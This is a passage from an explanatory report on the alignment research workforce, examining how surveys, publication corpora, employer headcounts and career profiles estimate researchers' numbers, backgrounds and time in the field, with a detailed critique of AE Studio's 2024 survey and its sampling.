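# Who alignment researchers are: surveys, publication data and career profiles on their backgrounds and time in the field

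## What is being measured, and from what sources

Alignment research is technical work on making AI systems act as their developers and users intend. It is part of the wider field of AI safety, which covers any work to prevent serious harm from AI, including evaluation, security and sometimes policy. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) makes a similar distinction. It includes organisational processes and governance standards in AI safety, and treats alignment as the technical problem of keeping highly capable systems compatible with human values, even under hostile or unfamiliar conditions. Alignment researchers are generally scientists and engineers at AI companies, universities and nonprofits. Some experiment on existing models, for instance by testing whether a model will deceive its users or by studying its internal computations. Others prove theorems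 and reason about systems that nobody has built yet. The 80,000 Hours careers guide *AI safety technical research* places most of the field somewhere between pure experiment and pure theory.

The guide recommends a quantitative background, though not necessarily in computer science or machine learning (ML), the branch of AI in which programs learn from data. Exceptionally talented people have moved into alignment research from other quantitative fields, sometimes in under a year. No licence or degree identifies someone as an alignment researcher, and nobody keeps a register, so any account of researchers' backgrounds and time in the field has to rely on partial sources.

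### Why the workforce is in question

In the early 2010s much of the field was theoretical. In *Switching to AI Safety*, Irpan (2024) remembers complexity theory, bounded Turing machines and attempts to formalise agents that act to widen their own options. He enjoyed that kind of mathematics but doubted that any of it would matter. Ngo (2026), who worked on safety at DeepMind and later joined OpenAI, writes in *What just happened?* that a more experimental style began to spread around the time OpenAI was founded in 2015.

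In 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, a large language model, which learns from a vast body of text to predict what comes next. It showed signs of many abilities that people now expect from chatbots, but only a skilled user could draw them out. Getting such a model to do what its user wanted was an alignment problem with obvious commercial value, and in *Diary of a Doomer* Krueger dates the surge of alignment work rooted in current AI systems to that year. Ngo quotes the first paper from Anthropic, a company founded by former OpenAI staff. Its researchers argued that the field used to have a good excuse for not tackling alignment directly, because no general-purpose, highly capable AI existed to study, but that language models had removed that excuse. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) puts the technical AI safety workforce at about 300 full-time equivalents in 2022 and about 600 in 2025,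 where one full-time equivalent is one person's full-time work or the same amount of work split among part-time workers.

People disagree about who made this change. Wentworth (2024), in *The Field of AI Alignment*, blames newcomers. Wentworth thinks most of the field works on problems because they are easy, like the drunk who looks for his keys under the streetlight, and attributes this partly to selection. If two new graduates get short grants, the one who picks a hard problem gets nowhere and leaves, while the one who picks an easy problem has something to show after a few months and keeps getting funded. But Wentworth mostly blames recruitment. On this account, the main way into alignment has been through student clubs tied to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and these clubs bring in ordinary science and engineering undergraduates who lack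 the depth that the hard problems need.

Such clubs did spread quickly. Anchorage Daily News' *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023) reported AI safety groups on about 20 American and European campuses, all started within the previous year and a half. That count doesn't show how many members went on to do alignment research. A reviewer of Wentworth's essay also objects that it gets checkable facts wrong, including the technical background of people in MATS, a fellowship programme that places newcomers with research mentors.

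Krueger, a professor who was arguing about AI risk years before GPT-3, says that AI researchers who had dismissed alignment took it up once language models made it useful. From 2021, he says, professors who had been in AI at least as long as he had began to voice worries about human extinction. Irpan's move fits this account. After eight years on a robotics team, he joined Google DeepMind's safety team in the summer of 2024, in part because the field had by then gained plenty of non-theoretical work that suited his skills. Krueger also recalls an earlier phase, before the professors changed their minds, when students wanted to work on alignment and their professors told them it was a waste of time.

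According to Ngo's history, the people who led the turn to experimental work were already in alignment. Paul Christiano was doing significant alignment research by 2013. Christiano, Geoffrey Irving and Jan Leike each proposed a way to supervise AI systems too capable for people to check unaided. All three went on to work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the model is trained towards the ones they prefer. Dario Amodei, lead author of an early agenda for experimental research, pushed OpenAI to build larger language models, partly because he thought safety research needed them.

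Wentworth gives his impression of how recruitment works, and Krueger and Ngo recall events they took part in. None of them counts researchers, and they could all be right. A few veterans can set a direction that hundreds of newcomers then follow, and a headcount taken afterwards would find mostly newcomers. So data on who works in the field cannot show who turned it towards language models. Such data might show whether most of today's researchers arrived recently, whether they came from established careers elsewhere, and how many were in the field before large language models.

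### Tenure and career age

Experience needs two separate measures. Tenure is the number of years a person has worked on alignment or AI safety, and career age is the number of years they have worked in research or any profession. Someone with one year of tenure may be a recent graduate or a professor with twenty years in ML, and a survey that asks only about tenure counts them the same. Here, a beginner is someone like the graduate, who is new to both alignment and professional work, and a convert is someone like the professor, who came to alignment after an established career in another field, including other areas of ML.

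| | Career age under 8 years | Career age 8 years or more |
|---|---|---|
| Tenure under 3 years | A graduate in the first year of a safety fellowship | A professor with twenty years in ML and one in alignment |
| Tenure 3 years or more | Someone who went straight from university into alignment five years ago | Someone with fifteen years in alignment and no other career, or a physicist who moved over ten years ago after ten years in physics |

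The cut-offs of three and eight years are arbitrary, but some people do fall in the top right-hand cell. Irpan was there in August 2024, with eight years in robotics and a few weeks in safety. *New talent is coming to AI safety. What happens next?* was written by 13 people who also fall in that cell. They had on average 15 years of experience in technology, law, policy and other professions when they described their move into AI safety.

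The bottom right-hand cell includes both people who have worked on alignment for their whole careers and people who switched to it long ago. Subtracting tenure from career age distinguishes them, because it gives the number of years each person spent outside the field, which is zero for the alignment researcher with fifteen years' experience and ten for the physicist. The difference doesn't show what they did in those years, so prior field needs its own data.

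Career length and time in the field can rank the same two people in opposite orders. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, has had a longer career than Christiano but has spent less time in AI safety. Aaronson taught Christiano when Christiano was an undergraduate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Christiano then worked part-time on AI safety during his doctorate in quantum computing, and later left quantum computing for AI. When Aaronson later tried to bring complexity theory into AI safety, he described himself as following in his student's footsteps.

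Christiano's history also shows that the start of a researcher's tenure can be hard to define. By Ngo's account, he was active from 2010 on LessWrong, a forum where much early discussion of alignment took place, and was doing significant research by 2013. He worked part-time during his doctorate and full-time after it. His tenure could be counted from any of these points, and the choice changes it by several years. Doctorates create a similar problem for measuring career age, since a person starting a first job after a five-year PhD already has five years' experience if the PhD counts as work.

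For identifying people who joined the field before large language models, start date matters more than length of service. The minimum tenure of someone who arrived before GPT-3 rises every year, from about four years in a survey of spring 2024 to more than six at the end of 2026. Identical tenure figures from surveys taken two years apart would therefore describe different cohorts.

### What surveys, papers and profiles can record

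Community surveys ask researchers directly how long they have worked in the field, usually through an open link. AE Studio, a technology company, posted its *Survey for alignment researchers* on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for the field, as an anonymous web form expected to take ten to fifteen minutes. For each researcher who completed it, the company promised to donate $40 to an AI safety organisation of that person's choice. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports data from about 125 alignment researchers.

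A questionnaire can collect information that no public record holds, such as when a person began to think of their work as alignment, or why they changed field. But nobody checks the answers, and an opt-in survey includes only people who see it and choose to reply. The reward for replying may skew the sample further, since a donation to a safety organisation means more to someone who already cares about those organisations than to an ML professor who took up alignment because it was useful.

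Publication analysts choose a set of papers, called a corpus, and record each paper's authors, their affiliations, and the date. *What holds AI safety together?*, a project by a group of social-science doctoral students, uses a corpus of 200 AI safety papers from 2015 to 2025. An author's first alignment paper can serve as the start of their tenure, and their earlier papers can show a prior field and a minimum career age. None of this depends on people's memory or willingness to fill in a form. But this method underestimates tenure, because people start working in the field before their first paper appears, and it misses those who never publish.

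A corpus filtered for another purpose can be unsuitable for measuring tenure. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) studies who writes papers with whom. Its author networks exclude everyone with a single paper, because they would otherwise be too sparse to analyse. That leaves 4,564 authors, or 22% of the total, which implies a total of about 20,700. The filter makes sense for studying collaboration, but it would badly distort a study of tenure, since a person who arrived last year has seldom had time to publish twice.

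Career profiles are LinkedIn pages, CVs and staff biographies that list people's degrees and jobs with dates, as well as first-person accounts like Irpan's. They are the best source for career age and prior field because they cover the years before a person became involved in alignment, but people choose what to list. Clay, in *Where do AI safety fellows go?*, collected profiles of former safety fellows and warns that they are much less likely to mention the less competitive, more junior programmes on LinkedIn. Those programmes often come first in a career, so a profile that omits one may make the person's time in the field look shorter than it is.

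### Populations, samples and the people who do not answer

The population, meaning the whole group a study aims to describe, is here everyone doing alignment research on a given date. The sampling frame is the list or channel through which its members can enter a study, and the sample is the set of people whose data the study obtains. Government statisticians often have very good frames. *Nonresponse Bias Analyses at the National Center for Education Statistics* (Bose, 2001) describes American school surveys that draw on a complete list of public schools and their enrolments, so analysts can compare the schools that replied with all public schools. Alignment research has no such list. The frame of a forum survey is whoever reads the post or gets the link from a colleague.

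A survey posted on a forum can miss people in two ways. An ML professor who never visits the forum is outside the sampling frame, while a researcher who sees the post but doesn't take the survey is a non-respondent. *Big Picture AI Safety* interviewed 17 experts in 2023 and early 2024, chosen for varied opinions and backgrounds, seniority, and how easy they were to reach. This is a sensible way to collect views but would be a poor way to estimate average tenure. The interviewer also approached staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which played a large part in the field's early history, but none was available, so non-response left out one identifiable school of thought.

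Bose gives the standard formula for the damage:

> bias of the respondents' average = share not responding × (respondents' average − non-respondents' average)

If a share *p* of people don't respond, and the average is *R* for respondents and *N* for non-respondents, then the true average for everyone is (1 − *p*) × *R* + *p* × *N*. The respondents' average therefore exceeds the true average by *p* × (*R* − *N*).

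Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers, of whom 200 answer a survey and report an average tenure of 5 years, while the 800 who do not answer average 3. The true average is 3.4 years, so the survey overstates it by 0.8 × (5 − 3) = 1.6 years. If long-serving researchers are too busy to answer, so that respondents average 3 years and nonrespondents 5, the true average is 4.6, the bias is −1.6, and the field looks newer than it is. The formula also works for a share, such as the proportion who joined after 2020, because a share is an average of ones and zeros, but it does not work for a median.

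Nonresponse bias depends on both the share of people who don't respond and how much they differ from those who do, so a low response rate alone is weak evidence of bias. The National Research Council's *Nonresponse Bias* (2013) cites a compilation of 59 studies in which response rates had very little correlation with measured bias. It also describes a test in which the Pew Research Center ran one survey with a 25% response rate and a more thorough version with a 50% rate. The results were statistically indistinguishable in 77 of 84 comparisons.

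Survey results are biased when the thing being measured also affects who replies. The National Research Council gives volunteering as an example. Volunteers answer surveys more readily than other people, so surveys with low response rates overstate how common volunteering is. This difference persists within demographic groups, so reweighting the sample by characteristics such as age or sex cannot remove the bias. An unpaid survey of alignment researchers could have the same problem if attachment to the community makes people more likely both to reply and to have stayed in the field for years. Weighting the answers by employer would not help if the longest-serving researchers at each company were the ones who replied.

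The formula can't be calculated for an opt-in survey, because nobody knows how many researchers saw the link and ignored it, but it still gives a sense of scale. When nonrespondents greatly outnumber respondents, *p* is close to one and the bias is nearly as large as the difference between the two groups, so a bigger sample reduces the bias less than one might expect. In the invented field above, doubling the respondents from 200 to 400 would reduce the bias only from 1.6 years to 1.2 if the gap stayed at two years.

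## Who counts as an alignment researcher

Estimates of the number of alignment researchers range from about 600 to a few thousand, and much of the variation comes from decisions about whom to include. A count can be based on what people call themselves, who employs them, their job titles, or what they have published. These four criteria give the same answer for a scientist on an AI company's alignment team who regularly writes alignment papers, but conflicting answers for the people in this table.

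| | Self-description | Employer | Job title | Published work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer at an AI company who trains safety classifiers | Depends on whether the question says "safety" or "alignment" | Depends on the team | Usually too generic to tell | Often none |
| Professor who works on robustness and never says "alignment" | No | Only if the counter lists the research group | No | Yes, if the corpus covers robustness |
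| Independent researcher, two days a week | Yes | No | Only if self-chosen | Yes, if forum posts count |
| Doctoral student on a safety fellowship | Probably yes | Once, twice or not at all | "Fellow" gives it away, "PhD student" doesn't | Perhaps not yet |

A safety classifier is a model that screens what users ask a chatbot, or what it answers, and blocks dangerous material. 80,000 Hours lists research against misuse as an approach to AI safety, so an engineer who works on classifiers clearly fits in that field. The work is less clearly alignment, since a filter catches bad behaviour without changing the chatbot that produced it. The engineer might therefore answer yes to a survey question about safety and no to one about alignment. Leaving out all engineers would be a mistake, because many of those who do experimental safety research are software engineers. But job titles such as "member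 of technical staff" don't show whether someone works on safety, and counting by employer works only if the counter knows which team each person is on.

Robustness research aims to keep a model working properly when its inputs are unfamiliar or designed to fool it. Academics often do this work without mentioning catastrophic risk, though 80,000 Hours thinks it could be highly relevant to preventing an AI catastrophe. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed AI experts and found that 30% of the academics had never come across the term "the AI alignment problem" or had only heard of it. A publication search would include robustness researchers if its corpus counted robustness as safety, but it would then also include people who want more reliable image recognition and have no interest in what advanced AI might do. The researchers it found would only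 partly overlap with those who describe themselves as alignment researchers, because self-description depends on a person's purpose rather than their subject.

A count based on staff lists or papers will miss an independent researcher who posts only on forums. If that researcher works two days a week, a count that includes them can record either one person or 0.4 of a full-time equivalent (FTE), and the choice affects how new the field looks. Suppose a field has 500 full-time researchers, 200 of whom arrived recently, and another 250 recent arrivals who each work two days a week. Recent arrivals are then 450 of 750 people (60%), but 300 of 600 FTEs (50%).

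A doctoral student on a fellowship can appear in an employer-based count twice, under the university group and the fellowship, or not at all if the count excludes temporary posts. There are enough fellows for this to affect the total. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* cites an estimate by Kairos and Constellation, two organisations that help people enter the field, that about 2,000 AI safety research fellows will train in 2026. If each fellowship lasted three months full-time, they would add up to 500 full-time equivalents over the year, close to the best-known figure for the entire technical field. Since fellowships exist to bring in newcomers, a count that includes fellows will show a much less experienced field than one that excludes them.

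### Counting people at safety organisations

Stephen McAleese's *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that there were about 600 technical FTEs in 2025, up from 300 in 2022. He decides who counts by employer. For the 2025 count, he listed every technical AI safety organisation he could find, using web searches and Google's Gemini Deep Research tool, with some data from Ryan Kidd of the MATS fellowship. He then made what he calls an intuitive guess at each organisation's FTEs, based on its team page, LinkedIn, its output and the people associated with that output. The entries add up to 629 FTEs, of which 604 belong to the 67 organisations still active in 2025. A separate list of governance, policy and advocacy organisations adds 500 FTEs, for a total of about 1,100.

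Not all of the 604 do alignment research. The largest entry is the British government's AI Security Institute, with 50, followed by Anthropic with 40 and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, with 31. McAleese also includes several AI security firms. Another 48 FTEs belong to MATS, Constellation and the London centre LISA, which largely train researchers or give them somewhere to work. The entries for university groups add up to about 125, a fifth of the total. Individuals mostly don't appear, though Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, and Roman Yampolskiy are listed with one FTE each.

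McAleese treated individuals differently in 2022. He defined AI safety, which he equated with alignment, as work to reduce existential risk from advanced AI, so he left out areas such as the safety of self-driving cars. He counted scientists, engineers and analysts as researchers. After a reader pointed out that he was counting some Alignment Forum writers twice, once individually and once under their employers, he looked up everyone who had posted there in roughly the previous six months. He found about 80 people outside the organisations on his list, including independent researchers, other academics and participants in programmes such as MATS.

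More than a quarter of the 2022 total came from a search of published work, and the 2025 list has no equivalent category. The independent researcher and the doctoral student therefore had a reasonable chance of being counted in 2022 but a much smaller chance in 2025. But the 2025 list also includes organisations that McAleese had missed before. He calculates that the technical workforce has grown by about 21% a year, but the doubling between his two headcounts partly reflects these changes in method.

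### Objections to the count

Most of the readers' objections to the 2025 figure suggest that it is too low. One reader was surprised by how few researchers McAleese counted at Anthropic and Google DeepMind. He replied that he had used the companies' research agendas and publications, and had tried to count teams working full-time on technical safety or interpretability, the study of models' internal computations. He accepted that his count might be out of date, since both companies were growing quickly, and that employees who sometimes work on safety could add up to many more FTEs. Another reader said Google DeepMind's safety team had over 40 people, compared with McAleese's estimate of 30.

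Errors of that size would change the total by a smaller proportion, because Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI together account for only 85 of the 604 FTEs. Tripling all three figures would raise the total by 170, to 774.

Another reader noticed that Apart Research, a safety research organisation, appeared twice, with 10 FTEs in one row and 40 in the other, and asked whether hackathon volunteers explained the difference. McAleese said it was a mistake. The list now has one row for Apart, with 30 FTEs, and the active total has fallen only slightly, from 620 to 604. Still, three different figures for one organisation show how rough each entry is.

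The objection about academics is more serious. A reader who works on technical safety at a university argued that McAleese had counted the people at AI safety organisations, and that many others do safety work at places that don't describe themselves that way. The reader granted that some employees of safety organisations do other things, but expected the count to miss more people than it wrongly included. McAleese agreed and gave the example of a language-model researcher who splits their time between ordinary benchmark tests and new alignment methods. His count would leave this person out, and he said he might add an "other" category. The reader answered that some researchers work almost entirely on safety and still don't use the label, and suggested looking at Chinese institutes. The technical list has one group in China, at Peking University.

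McAleese's non-technical list gave 25 FTEs to the University of Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. Someone who works there complained that this was too high, because perhaps a quarter of the centre's work concerned the governance of highly advanced AI and the rest was broader ethics and humanities research. McAleese said he had tried to guess what fraction of each organisation worked on safety and might have guessed too high. A count can therefore overstate the number of academic researchers by including a whole research centre, as well as understate it by leaving one out.

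One reader estimated the undercount from McAleese's own revisions. In 2022 McAleese estimated that the field had fewer than 50 technical researchers in 2016, and by 2025 he had raised that 2016 figure to more than 100. The reader reasoned that if McAleese keeps discovering people who have been in the field for years, the current total should probably be 50 to 100% higher, or roughly 900 to 1,200. McAleese replied that he had added organisations but had also changed how he projected their sizes into the past, which raised the early figures without any new discoveries. His revisions are therefore weak evidence for any particular correction, although they fit the other signs of an undercount.

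### Larger estimates and company headcounts

In *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, written for 80,000 Hours, Qureshi (2026) makes the same criticism as the academic reader, that the total of 1,100 might be an undercount because it includes only organisations that explicitly brand themselves as working on AI safety. Qureshi estimates that a few thousand people focus on the most important risks from highly advanced AI, but doesn't show a calculation. This estimate includes policy and other non-technical work, so it is comparable to McAleese's total of 1,100, not his count of 600 technical researchers. If technical researchers were the same share of the field as in McAleese's lists, a total of 3,000 would include about 1,600 of them.

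Data on BlueDot Impact's alumni also give some support to an estimate well above 1,100. BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, has reached more than 7,000 people, and 80,000 Hours reports that nearly 1,000 of them now have full-time AI safety roles. If the field had only 1,100 people, about nine in ten would have come through BlueDot, which is hard to believe. Either the field is considerably larger or many of BlueDot's alumni hold jobs that McAleese would not count. The same 80,000 Hours guide says that over a thousand people were working full-time on AI risk by 2025, but it cites McAleese for that figure, so it is not an independent check.

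The organisation's earlier estimates had wide ranges. For 2022, 80,000 Hours estimated that around 300 people did technical safety research, with a 90% confidence interval of 76 to 536 FTEs. *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people working*, posted in early 2023, puts the number of people working directly on preventing an AI catastrophe at about 400, with an interval of 200 to 1,000. About three quarters of them, again around 300, did technical research. The post adds a very uncertain estimate of 800 people in complementary roles. These central figures match McAleese's for 2022, but the lower end of the first interval, 76, is about a quarter of his number. McAleese gives no interval for 2025.

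AI companies could remove some of the uncertainty by publishing figures for their own staff. For *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson (2026) asked four of them for these figures. When they declined, she turned to Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London. Glass.ai identified 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, 119 of them at Anthropic. The four companies together had more than 11,000 employees. These results appear in Mint's reprint of the March 2026 column, *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*

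Glass.ai crawled LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources. It looked for people who align AI tools with human values, keep them secure, or stop them from sending users into psychosis. It also included people with generic titles such as "member of technical staff", fellows on temporary contracts, and participants in bug bounties, which reward people for reporting flaws. The method is not public beyond that outline. Olson doesn't explain how Glass.ai decided that someone with a generic title worked on safety, or how many of the remaining 254 people worked at each of the other three companies. It is also unclear how many of the 373 were fellows or bug-bounty participants. Including bug-bounty participants in a count of full-time staff is odd, since they are usually outsiders.

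Six months earlier, McAleese had listed 85 FTEs at the same companies, with no entry for xAI. Hiring may explain some of the difference, but most of it is probably due to scope. McAleese tried to count full-time technical safety teams, while Glass.ai looked for anyone who might be working to make AI safe. The engineer who trains safety classifiers would very likely be in Glass.ai's count but might not be in McAleese's.

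OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic still told Olson that her figures were too low, though none gave her a different number. According to the column in Mint, Anthropic said that 119 "materially understates" how many of its staff spend their working day reducing AI risks, and that safety was part of the work of all its key teams. The companies have an interest in a high number. But if Anthropic's description is right, even a complete list of safety teams would miss some of the people who work on safety.

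Olson's count of safety staff at these companies appears to be the most recent, but it is quickly going out of date. Anthropic's workforce grew from about 940 at the end of 2024 to 5,300 by 30 September 2026, according to the share-sale filing described in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026). That total includes all employees, so it can't be used to update the figure of 119.

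### Surveys of AI experts and safety leaders

Discussions of alignment often draw on surveys of "AI experts" or "AI safety leaders". Both groups differ from alignment researchers and barely resemble each other. In autumn 2023 Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research organisation, surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. Alignment researchers could enter this sample only by publishing at those venues, like any other AI researcher. The surveyed population therefore includes the robustness professor but not an independent researcher who writes only forum posts.

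Field's survey drew on a similar population. Field emailed 1,090 people and received 111 responses. Most of those emailed had written papers for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. The rest included about 100 doctoral students in machine learning, about 20 LinkedIn contacts, and safety researchers who had taken part in the ERA fellowship in Cambridge.

Respondents classified themselves by choosing the description that best fitted their current work. Two thirds chose academic research in AI or a related field and 16% chose industry. Only 9%, or ten people, chose AI safety, and most of them came from the ERA fellowship. A doctoral student on a safety fellowship could honestly have chosen either academic research or AI safety. Concern about AI risk would not have separated the groups any better, because 77% of all respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned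 about catastrophic risks. Field's results are therefore useful for understanding machine-learning researchers, but provide very little information about the background of people in alignment.

The organisers of the 2026 Summit on Existential Security surveyed a much narrower group. The summit is a small meeting for people they describe as leaders and key thinkers in AI safety and existential risk. They collected answers in February 2026, and 59 attendees agreed to make theirs public. A doctoral student on a first fellowship would be unlikely to be invited, and some invitees may do no technical research. One critic objected that the invitations favoured a single school of thought, representing perhaps 30% of thinking about AI safety. An organiser replied that this was fair for an event about existential risk. Another commenter named several groups outside that school, including academic machine-learning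 researchers and people close to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

The median attendee put the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 at 25%. Qureshi reports that the median AI researcher in Grace's survey gave at least a 5% chance to extinction or a comparable disaster. The questions differed and were asked more than two years apart, but much of the gap probably comes from who was asked. The choice of population would also affect estimates of experience. Leaders have usually been in a field longer than the people they lead, so the average time in the field among summit attendees would probably be too high for alignment researchers as a whole. An average from Field's ten safety researchers, most of them recruited through a fellowship, would probably be too low.

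## Years in the field, as researchers report them

The most direct evidence on time in the field comes from a survey AE Studio ran in early 2024. About 75% of respondents had worked on alignment for more than a year and about 40% for two years or more, so the typical respondent had spent less than two years in the field. This may not hold for alignment researchers in general, because the result depends on who responded and how they understood the question.

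### How AE Studio found its respondents

AE Studio ran two surveys at once, one for technical alignment researchers and one for people in effective altruism (EA) who did no technical alignment work. Its *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports roughly 125 responses to the first and 250 to the second. Nearly all respondents came through posts on LessWrong and the EA Forum. The company posted *Survey for alignment researchers* on LessWrong on 3 February 2024 and published the results three months later.

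The form first asked about respondents themselves, including their role in the field and how involved they were, and then gave them several standard personality and morality questionnaires. Respondents then rated statements about alignment twice, once for themselves and once as they expected the community to answer. Two people who commented on *Survey for alignment researchers* had needed 20 and 30 minutes instead of the advertised 10 to 15, and the company replied that its estimate left out the optional written answers. A question about time in the field takes seconds to answer, but anyone who gave up during the personality questions dropped out of the sample.

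AE Studio donated $40 for each eligible respondent, defined in a footnote as an alignment researcher who currently has grant funding. Read literally, that excludes salaried staff at Anthropic or OpenAI, though AE Studio probably meant anyone paid to do the work. This requirement applied only to the donation. When a reader asked whether "alignment researcher" included MATS participants or people who had only taken an introductory course, AE Studio encouraged "anyone who is associated with alignment" to respond, and it later kept almost all respondents in its analysis.

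AE Studio stopped paying for new responses on 9 March, when its surveys had raised about $10,000. Berg told a reader that this was because of the budget and that he would keep accepting answers until he had finished the analysis, so the 93 donations from the alignment survey are a minimum for the number of eligible respondents. The donations are also a clue to who replied. About two thirds went to two training programmes: AI Safety Camp, which mostly helps junior researchers enter the field, received 37, and MATS received 26. The research organisation FAR AI received 11.

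### What the respondents reported

The company reported in its main write-up that roughly 40% of alignment researchers had been "involved in the space" for two or more years. In a reply to a critic, it said that about 75% had been "doing this work" for more than a year. If both figures come from the same question, about 25% had been in the field for a year or less, 35% for between one and two years, and 40% for two years or more.

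| Time in alignment | Share of respondents | People, out of 124 | Approximate start |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year or less | 25% | 31 | Early 2023 or later |
| Between one and two years | 35% | 43 | Early 2022 to early 2023 |
| Two years or more | 40% | 50 | Early 2022 or before |

Berg gave the exact sample size, 124, in the comments on the EA Forum copy of *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*. If the people in the middle band were spread evenly across it, the median tenure was about 1.7 years. A share of 40% in a random sample of 124 would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points, and the uncertainty here is larger because the sample wasn't random.

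OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, a little over 14 months before the survey opened, so someone with under two years in the field in early 2024 didn't necessarily join because of it. Everyone in the longest band and much of the middle band had started before the release. They made up at least 40% of the sample, or about two thirds if start dates in the middle band were evenly spread. Respondents who started before GPT-3 all fall in the longest band, so they made up at most 40% of the sample, and the published figures aren't detailed enough to narrow that down.

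Most respondents were under 30, which also limits how long their earlier careers could have been. A 29-year-old who finished a first degree at 22 has had at most seven years of work or research since, less than the eight years used earlier to mark an established career. Converts were therefore a minority of this sample. But about half of LessWrong's users are also under 30, so AE Studio might have got a young sample there even if the field as a whole were older.

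Men made up 84% of the sample. Berg and colleagues also report about nine men for every woman, which is consistent with the 84% if about 7% of respondents gave another answer or none. About 80% of respondents had some kind of funding for their work.

Another 18%, or about 22 people, said they were leading or helping to lead an alignment organisation. AE Studio takes this as a sign that the sample covered different levels of seniority, but alignment organisations are small. McAleese's 2025 list has about nine full-time equivalents per active organisation. If each had two leaders, leaders would make up 22% of the field. Some leaders may also have founded their organisations only recently.

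AE Studio has published the anonymised answers to both surveys in a code repository called *alignment survey dashboard*, which should allow a finer breakdown of time in the field. When a commenter from MATS asked whether newer researchers were less predominantly male, the company compared respondents on either side of several thresholds, starting at six months. It reported about five men per woman for the six-month split, eight for the one-year split and nine for the others.

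The write-up has no comparable data on what respondents had studied or where they had worked before. It does report their opinions on whether alignment researchers need a background in computer science, mathematics, physics, engineering or something similar.

### The dispute over who replied

One person who commented on the results had abandoned the survey because it was long and many of the compulsory questions didn't interest them. They also suspected that a little-known, for-profit company would put off many potential respondents. They guessed that the sample therefore leaned heavily towards people who were less involved and valued their time less, and expected a junior group, often without full-time positions, whose "leaders" ran young and sometimes informal organisations. The commenter called this speculation from memory, though they were themselves an example of the non-response that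 worried them.

AE Studio replied that the critic's expectations while taking the survey were poor evidence of who had actually responded. It listed respondents' employers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Redwood Research and METR, and said that 80% of respondents had funding and 75% had over a year's experience. It considered these basically the people it had meant to reach. It also argued that $40 for 15 minutes paid researchers about $160 an hour. For someone who took 30 minutes, the rate was only $80.

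The list of employers shows that AE Studio's survey reached people at many organisations, but not that it represented those organisations proportionally. The list has 25 entries, but AI Safety Camp appears under both its full name and its abbreviation, so it covers 24 organisations. One respondent was enough to put an organisation on the list, so as few as 24 respondents could account for all of them, and the other 100 could be students, fellows or independent researchers. Google DeepMind, one of the field's largest employers, is missing, although respondents could choose not to name their employer. To show proportional representation, AE Studio would have had to publish the number of respondents at each organisation and compare it with the organisation's size.

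The share with funding is better evidence, because it rules out a sample of mostly hobbyists. But a stipend for a three-month fellowship also counts as funding, so a mostly funded sample can still be mostly junior. Similarly, 75% of respondents had been in the field for more than a year, as AE Studio stressed, but 60% had been in it for less than two. The critic's guess that respondents were mostly junior is therefore compatible with the company's claim to have reached its intended population.

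Applying the company's own definition more strictly would not have changed the result much either. About a fifth of the sample had no funding. If all of them had been in the field for less than two years, removing them would raise the share with two years or more from 40% to 50%. If they had all been in the field for two years or more, removing them would lower it to 25%.

A respondent wrote on the EA Forum that they had heard about the survey in AI Safety Camp's Slack workspace when the programme's future funding was in doubt. The $40 donation was a strong reason for them to take part, and they weren't sure they had done enough to be called an alignment researcher. Berg replied that only seven of the 124 respondents had said they were involved with the Camp, and that its public appeal for money might explain why so many people chose it to receive the donation.

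If those seven were all newcomers, leaving them out would raise the share with two years or more only to 43%. But other people may have come through the same channel without reporting an affiliation. If all 37 people who gave their donation to the Camp had under two years' tenure, removing them would raise the share to 57%. That is an extreme assumption, since experienced researchers might well support a programme in financial trouble. Still, a single message in a chat group could affect the result by more than ordinary sampling error.

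The same respondent noticed that about 55% of the researchers with a published paper supported pausing AI development, compared with about 75% of those without one. AE Studio puts support in the whole sample at over 60% in one place and roughly two thirds in another. Together, these figures imply that roughly 40% to 70% of respondents had published a paper. The sample therefore included many people with research experience as well as many who had yet to publish.

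AE Studio says its key results hold up under stricter inclusion criteria. Those results mostly concern opinions and personality, which may differ little between newcomers and veterans. Time in the field is much more likely to depend on who is included, so AE Studio's claim doesn't show that the figures for it hold up too.

Figures from MATS provide a limited outside check on AE Studio's sample. In the winter 2023–24 MATS programme, there were four men for every woman among participants and 12 men for every woman among mentors, who are generally more established. AE Studio's sample had about nine men for every woman, which is between the two MATS ratios, as one would expect from a mixture of newcomers and experienced researchers. But it included only about a dozen women, and four more would have brought the ratio below seven.

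The companion survey of effective altruists drew similar criticism. Its respondents rated global health and animal welfare as more promising causes than AI risk. A commenter who worked on the much larger annual EA Survey objected that the most involved people in that survey gave AI risk and biosecurity the highest priority. Berg suggested that AE Studio had sampled more active people, since it had looked for those who spent over five hours a week on a cause. The commenter replied that the EA Survey showed the same pattern among more than 500 employees of EA organisations and more than 800 people working directly on EA causes.

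The two surveys worded their questions differently, so sampling may not explain the whole disagreement. Berg said he would give the larger survey's priority rankings more weight as a guide to action. The exchange is still relevant to tenure because AE Studio recruited both of its samples through forum posts and defended both by pointing to how active the respondents were. A sample of active people can still misrepresent active people as a group, and there was no larger survey of alignment researchers to compare AE Studio's sample with.

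### When a career in alignment begins

Even a perfectly representative sample would leave some doubt about what the answers mean. AE Studio described its tenure results both as time "involved in the space", which could include reading and attending meetings, and as time "doing this work", which suggests research. A respondent might have had either in mind.

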